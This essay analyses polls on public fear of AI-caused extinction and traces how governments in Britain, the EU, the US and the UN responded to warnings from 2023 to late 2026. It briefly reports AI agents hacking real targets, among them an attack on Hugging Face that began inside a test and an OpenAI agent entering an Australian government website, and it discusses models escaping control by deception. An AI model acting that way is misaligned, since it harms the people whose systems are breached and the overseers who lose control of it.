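Some people's answers may not reflect a settled view. Android Central (2025) reported that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, based on an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults for Yahoo. But 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If both figures are right, at least a tenth of respondents held both views.

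That isn't necessarily a contradiction, since people could use a fairly stupid AI to do something terrible. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. Most of the experts' warnings that autumn were about AI that people cannot control, so the public and the experts may agree that AI is dangerous but have different dangers in mind.

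### Why so few people put it first

The Argument also asked the 3,008 voters to name their two most important political issues, and only 6 percent included AI. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction left it off their list, and these voters made up a quarter of everyone surveyed. Most of the voters who did list AI must have had a reason other than extinction, such as jobs.

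A person could sensibly give both answers. The extinction question had no time frame, and a voter who expects extinction in 200 years may well care more about this year's rent. Voters may also think politicians can't do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed about a later poll, compared AI to the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

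Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. He compares it to the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the right was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would move AI up voters' list of priorities. Their poll predates the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's post, so AI may rank higher now.

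British polls show a similar gap between how many people agree with the warnings and how many treat the risk as a priority. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that when the subject of AI came up, 18 percent of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival and 50 percent of effects on everyday life, such as jobs. YouGov ran the poll in November 2023, in the week of the government's AI summit. The result fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that present harms worry people more. Another British survey asked people, without showing them a list, to name the most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. About 9 percent named AI, and 58 percent named climate change.

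### Support for slowing down

In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 70 percent of voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But agreeing with a statement in a poll doesn't require people to give anything up, and The Argument's result suggests that few of these voters would make reducing that risk their own priority.

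Support for a halt depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe. It published the poll in October 2025, the same month it called for a prohibition on superintelligence. When Public First, polling for Politico, gave people two options, 48 percent said AI is already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent said developers should carry on because of the benefits. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop until the safety of their systems could be evaluated, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

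Many people who prefer a pause to carrying on would presumably choose slowing down if a poll offered that option, so these results don't show that support for a pause collapsed within a year. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concluded that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Less drastic measures are even more popular. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

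It is harder to tell whether people want these measures because of extinction risk. In Politico's US sample, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48 percent wanted a pause. Based on those totals alone, the share who gave both answers could be from 11 to 48 percent. Even people who gave both might want a pause mainly to protect jobs.

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A politician who promised only to protect jobs might therefore satisfy many of the people who want AI regulated.

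### Whether the warnings changed opinion

Pollsters have to ask the same question before and after an event to show that opinion changed. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run surveys about AI are rare.

YouGov has repeatedly asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In 2016, 5 percent chose robots or AI. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), the share rose suddenly by 10 points in 2023, after six years of tracking. The warnings probably contributed to the rise, but YouGov's previous survey was in February 2022, before ChatGPT came out. People may have become worried because they had read Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, or because they had talked to a chatbot themselves.

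A survey of American local officials has the same problem. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compared 524 officials who answered in spring 2022 with 504 who answered in May and June 2023. Support for regulating AI rose significantly, and among Republican officials it went from a minority to a majority. The second survey began three weeks before the statement on extinction and ended three weeks after it, so much of the change probably came before the statement. The researchers point to ChatGPT's release but say they can't rule out other influences.

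The warnings had less effect on what people thought of first. In November 2023, YouGov found that 18 percent of Britons thought first of human survival, about the same as in the spring.

Polls from before and after September 2026 show surprisingly little movement. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought so at 63 percent in February. A YouGov poll in May put it at 71 percent, and the Associated Press poll published on 8 October, a month after Coxon's post, put it at 64 percent. The three pollsters asked slightly different questions, and Pew let people say they weren't sure, which 16 percent did. These differences could hide small changes, but a large rise in alarm would probably have shown up.

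Quinnipiac's results are more reliable because it used the same question each time. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55 percent. At the end of September it was 53 percent. The increase came months before the warnings.

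Fear for jobs is a more likely explanation for that increase. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026).

None of this rules out an effect on beliefs about extinction. Someone who said in February that AI was moving too fast, out of concern for workers, might give the same answer in October out of concern for everyone's survival. If a later poll finds more concern about survival, the pollster will have to separate the effect of Coxon's warning from that of the Hugging Face attack, which people learned about in the same few months.

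### Republicans and Democrats

American voters disagree more about what to do than about the danger. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down Politico's poll by 2024 vote. Seventeen percent of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and about 60 percent of Trump voters and 70 percent of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk. But Harris voters preferred pausing development to continuing it by 58 percent to 28, while Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44 to 40. InfoCom reports that nearly half of Trump voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if that meant taking risks. Hatz and colleagues had found that local officials were also further apart on policies than on AI's likely effects.

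The parties may also have moved apart during 2026. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the October poll by the Associated Press, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. Between the two polls, President Trump publicly opposed slowing AI down. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often follow their party's leaders on polarised issues. The change between the polls would fit that pattern, though two polls by different organisations are too few to establish it.

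### Other countries

Politico's poll covered 12,407 adults in six countries. In each country, 55 to 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Among Americans, 17 percent thought this almost certain, compared with an average of 12 percent across the six countries.

Support for a pause in AI development was just over half in Britain and Canada, 48 percent in France and the United States, and 45 percent in Germany. In every country, more people wanted a pause than wanted development to continue. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* slightly overstates these figures when it says that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause.

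All six are rich Western countries, and opinion elsewhere may be quite different. Gallup surveyed 37 countries and found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup asked about feelings in general, so the results don't show that people in those countries think extinction is impossible.

### Whether it matters who gives the warning

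About half of US respondents to a Politico poll thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings about extinction, while 26 percent called the warnings a marketing strategy, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible, because people can believe that executives fear AI and still not want them in charge of it.

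Neither result shows whether a warning from Amodei persuades more people than one from Hinton or Coxon. To find out, researchers would have to show the same text to randomly chosen groups under different names and compare their answers. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment about extinction. Field's small study gave AI experts texts by different authors, but the texts also made different arguments, so it couldn't separate the author's effect from the argument's.

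## What governments did after the warnings

A government that acts after a warning hasn't necessarily acted because of it. ChatGPT had been out for six months when the Center for AI Safety published its sentence about extinction in May 2023, so ministers had other reasons to think about AI. Four questions help to tell influence from coincidence:

1. Does an official text cite the warning?
2. Did the people who gave the warning advise the people who drafted the measure?
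3. Does the measure address the risk the warning named, which is extinction or loss of control, or some other problem with AI?
4. Would the government have acted anyway?

Politicians can quote a warning in support of a policy that officials settled years earlier, and officials can act on a warning without mentioning it. The fourth question, whether the warnings changed what governments did, therefore matters most, but nobody can know for certain what would have happened in 2023 without them. Dates help a little, because a warning can't have caused a plan that was already public, though it may have changed the plan later.

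### Brussels, London and Washington in 2023

On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the whole of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament. But the main policy she then praised, the EU's AI Act, dated from April 2021. On 11 May 2023, almost three weeks before the statement appeared, Parliament's committees had also voted to add rules for the large general models behind chatbots. Her newer idea, which other people had also proposed, was a global panel of scientists to report on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. The UN General Assembly created a panel of this kind in 2025, and Yoshua Bengio now co-chairs it.

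The warnings had more influence in Britain. In April 2023 the government promised £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, mainly to build the country's own abilities and get the technology safely into use. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. The official statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Extinction was therefore on Sunak's agenda six days before the joint sentence was published, partly because of three men who went on to sign it.

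Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety on 7 June. Later that month he chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had called in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI", to run the taskforce. Bengio and Paul Christiano joined as advisers. By September the taskforce had been renamed and was mostly testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak announced a permanent AI Safety Institute and quoted the sentence in full. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

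For Britain, the answer to each of the first three questions is yes. On the fourth, the government had created and funded the taskforce before the statement, but the taskforce's purpose changed while people worried about extinction were advising the government. It's hard to see why Britain would have set up that particular institute without those advisers.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The first day had sessions on misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability, loss of control, and the effects of advanced AI on society. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration which says that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, but doesn't mention extinction. The signatories promised to study the risks and keep discussing them, but the declaration didn't require anyone to slow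 AI development.

More than 100 organisations and campaigners, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. On the summit's first day, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, suggested in London that if an old man loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, that is existential for him.

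The declaration did influence the law. Its phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" also appears in an explanatory paragraph of the final AI Act, along with a worry about models that copy themselves. These passages explain why the act puts extra duties on models that pose a "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission's 2021 draft contained none of this. The warnings helped bring about those duties, but ChatGPT better explains why the act covers general models at all.

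President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October, two days before the summit. It required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. The order was aimed at models that might help someone make biological weapons or might escape human control through deception, the two main routes to extinction. It didn't cite the Center for AI Safety's statement. *Politico* later reported that the RAND Corporation had helped shape the order's requirements after receiving more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of work on extinction risk.

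Most of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy, workers and other present harms, and Biden's staff had been working on those since at least 2022. They would probably have written that part anyway. The reporting rule is the part that owes most to people worried about catastrophe. (It may also owe something to Hollywood. Bruce Reed, a senior aide, told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain.)

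Price noted that the question of existential risk had reached "some surprising tables" even before Bletchley, including the White House and 10 Downing Street. Within a year and a half, at least one of them had stopped discussing it.

### How much survived 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as his party's platform had promised the previous summer. In February his vice-president, JD Vance, went to Paris for a summit in the series that had begun at Bletchley. The French hosts had dropped "safety" from the event's name and called it the AI Action Summit. Vance told the other leaders, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

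Days later, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The change affected its work on present harms more than its work on extinction risk. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but it kept working on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that summer it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. In June, its American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

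By then, the United States had a new administration and other leaders had changed their minds about what they could gain from AI, but nobody had refuted the warnings. The measures that lasted were the ones that were hard to undo. The British institute had staff and a budget, and only the EU's legislators could repeal the AI Act. A president, however, can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, and a declaration lapses when its signatories lose interest.

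American states can also pass laws that a president cannot simply cancel. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, signed the milder SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and lists a model evading its developer's control as one possible cause.

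The link with the warnings is unusually direct here. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, and Encode, which later helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*, co-sponsored both bills. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. Without that campaign, California would probably have had no such law in 2025. The law requires developers to publish and report, but it leaves out the first bill's outside audits and shutdown requirement.

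### Washington's replies to the warnings of 2026

Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation within two days. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports on his speech of 10 September. He said it was easy to fall into a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity, and that fears of data centres and of change had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could reduce the dangers.

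Michael had led the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic over military use of its models, so he wasn't a neutral judge. His speech also shows a limit of the first question. An official can cite a warning in order to reject it, so the citation proves only that he knew about the warning.

Trump's own position was that the United States was winning and should carry on. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. He compared AI favourably to the Industrial Revolution and said that the government would encourage it and "watch it closely through the Department of Justice". One of his earlier executive orders had ruled out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a model, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause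 and superintelligence ban*.

### The Security Council and the talks with China

The next day France convened the UN Security Council to hear Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that Altman said people could "lose control of the future to AI", and that Amodei said badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which he thought every country could support, and for common standards for testing models.

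The speakers disagreed about how to respond. Bengio told the council not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, which he said was "not a law of nature" but a product of their own choices (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). Delangue, whose company was the victim of the July attack, asked for better disclosure of incidents but thought "fear-based narratives" were a bad basis for decisions (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026). He thought the biggest risk was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI.

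Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, gave the warnings their strongest official endorsement so far. He told the UN Security Council that the technology's founders had come with a "stark warning" and that governments could not ignore them "because they are right" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

His measures were much more modest than his language. He wanted rigorous testing of frontier models, government access to what the companies are doing, and stronger defences against AI-enabled attacks. Britain already had an institute for testing, and the companies had already offered access. His new promise was to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. The United States belongs to the G20, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same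 meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause development or build new global governance. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express.

Britain's testing also depends on American goodwill. Until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving the British institute early access to their models, CNA reported.

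The council had already discussed AI in 2023, when China said that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and again in 2024. At this meeting, heads of frontier AI companies appeared before it and asked for rules for the first time.

The United States and China then held two days of talks. Xi Jinping told Trump at the White House on 24 September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). On 25 September the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. Supporters of a treaty to limit AI have reason to welcome the channel, because a treaty would need one first. But there is little sign that either government was responding to warnings about extinction in particular. They had begun discussing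 the notification system before the Security Council met, and it covers incidents that threaten national security. Biden and Xi had also agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

### An accord that nobody can enforce

On 29 September Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that he called "morally binding". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

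- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including controls against hacking and against biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

The third layer resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, published 17 days earlier, and Amodei signed the accord. This is fairly good evidence of influence on the second question. But he had asked for evaluators with the same access as employees, and the quoted passages provide only for an independent auditor. They also omit his second step, a limit on how fast companies may progress. He told reporters that the accord was "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts this with the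 view of Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated the accord as complete.

The companies wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Until then, a company that skips its audit risks only embarrassment. The accord was still a change for the administration, whose vice-president had mocked safety worries 19 months earlier. In early October Trump also put Jay Clayton in charge of a new AI taskforce. Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter rules, called the choice excellent.

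The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters on 9 October that the existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The act imposes binding duties on the most capable models, which the US federal government has not done. But the July attack began inside a test at an American company, and it is less clear how well a law built around products on the European market can prevent that. The 400 scientists who asked for international containment standards four days later evidently thought existing rules were not enough.

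### Bills in Congress and the midterm elections

Members of Congress had started work on AI legislation before Coxon's post. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. Senators rarely draft a bill in two days, so they must have started before the resignation.

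By November there were many more proposals. The table is based on a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Main danger addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican) and others | Require audits and incident reports; let the commerce secretary halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Catastrophes of several kinds |
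| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced development until a new federal body is ready | Loss of control, extinction |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Khanna (Democrat) | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Loss of control |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat) | Make companies able to shut down their systems; let the homeland security secretary order it | Catastrophic incidents |
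| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Let victims sue when AI agents hack them | Hacking |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat) | Set federal standards for the secure use of AI agents | Hacking |

The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar follows the warnings most closely. It defines superintelligence partly as AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, and its supporters cite the warnings of researchers and industry leaders, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. When he announced the bill, Sanders compared AI development to driving fast towards a cliff, where you have to brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

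The bill's pause would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 probably took about twice that, so the threshold is close to the one in the 2023 pause letter. That letter asked for a six-month pause, but the bill would stop companies from training or modifying such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had its rules in place, which could easily take years. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the proposal as coming amid calls from industry and government for a pause.

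Ted Lieu's bill has the simplest connection of all, since he signed the 2023 statement himself. Nobody had to advise him.

None of these proposals had become law by the beginning of December. The Democrats won both houses in the elections of 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That makes hearings and votes much more likely, but it doesn't make a ban likely, because Trump can veto one. With every member voting, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 56 seats, the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators even if they all voted together. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

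Lau and colleagues think voters appear to have given Congress a mandate to deal with AI. In an exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two, and people had strong feelings about data centres. Crowell & Moring count more than 40 successful ballot measures to restrict them. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, counts about 33 passed out of roughly 45 on the ballot, and says voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Opposing data centres for these reasons doesn't imply opposing superintelligence.

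After the election Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda "on day 1". The party's leaders have committed to much less. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

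### Whether the warnings or the break-ins did more

The warnings of autumn 2026 came amid a series of real incidents. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Politicians who acted that month could have been responding to Coxon's post, the hacking, or both.

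The accord's controls against models that hack "in unintended ways" look like a response to the incidents, and Basu describes the accord as Washington's answer to a run of safety failures. The bills on liability and on secure agents also deal with hacking. A new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction. Proposals about superintelligence and recursive self-improvement look more like a response to the warnings, because no incident so far has involved either.

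Proposed changes to one bill show both influences. In November, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act. Her version would expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose and audit their use of recursive self-improvement, the danger that Coxon, Amodei and the employees' statement had stressed. The hacking alone would not easily explain that requirement. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

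The measures governments have adopted in 2026 mostly concern incidents, while nearly all those aimed at extinction are still proposals. This may be because incidents persuade people who aren't persuaded by warnings. For example, a Republican who thinks superintelligence is science fiction could still want to stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into other people's computers.

From 2023 to early 2025, governments had prominent warnings but no incident comparable to the later attacks by AI agents on real targets, and much of what they did was voluntary or easy to cancel. The Trump administration dismissed those warnings and asked companies for outside audits only after the attacks.

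Incidents alone may not have been enough either. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but the accord, the Security Council meeting and the Sanders–Casar bill all came in the last nine days of September, after Coxon's post and Amodei's essay. Pariser considers the attack the turning point and says it reached people far outside the AI community. Narayanan and Kapoor credit Coxon's resignation instead. The dates don't show who is right, because the detailed reports on the attack appeared only on 26 August and an election was approaching. I'd guess that the attack made the warnings believable, and that politicians learned from the warnings what the attack might lead to. Amodei also used the attack this way in his essay.

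### The claim that warnings speed up the race

Some critics think the warnings have had the opposite of their intended effect, because a president who is told that AI could end the world also learns that it may be the most powerful thing anyone could own. Price quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial making a similar point, that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment" and weakens the case for regulation.

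The best evidence for this claim comes from the companies' own history. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, one of their first backers, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Fear of what somebody else would build also partly motivated the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic. Without the early warnings, at least one of today's frontier AI companies might not exist.

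The evidence is thinner for governments. At the signing of the accord, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. On the same day he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Nick Bostrom's book had made famous as the name of a danger. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a long essay that superintelligence could escape human control but would also give a decisive military advantage, and that the United States had to build it first. Five months later a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. The timing suggests that the commission may have got the idea from Aschenbrenner, but doesn't show that it did.

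This claim does no better on the four questions than many claims about good influence. When Trump explains why America must win, he talks about China and the Industrial Revolution, not anyone's fear of extinction. Governments also wanted to lead in AI long before the public warnings of 2023. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that year that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Profit and ordinary military rivalry explain all of this well enough.

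An extinction warning contains two claims, that AI will be enormously powerful and that nobody will be able to control it. A leader who believes both has no reason to race, since the winner would die with everyone else, but one who believes only the first has an excellent reason. A warning is therefore most likely to speed up the race when its author stresses the power, or adds that the right country must get there first, as Amodei does when he asks for a slower pace that preserves America's lead. Bengio's statement to the Security Council that the race threatens every nation is much harder to use as an argument for joining it.

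Even the government that most often repeats the claim about power may not be fully persuaded by it. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Members of both parties want to stop such sales, and the administration would presumably have stopped them already if it really expected there to be no second place.
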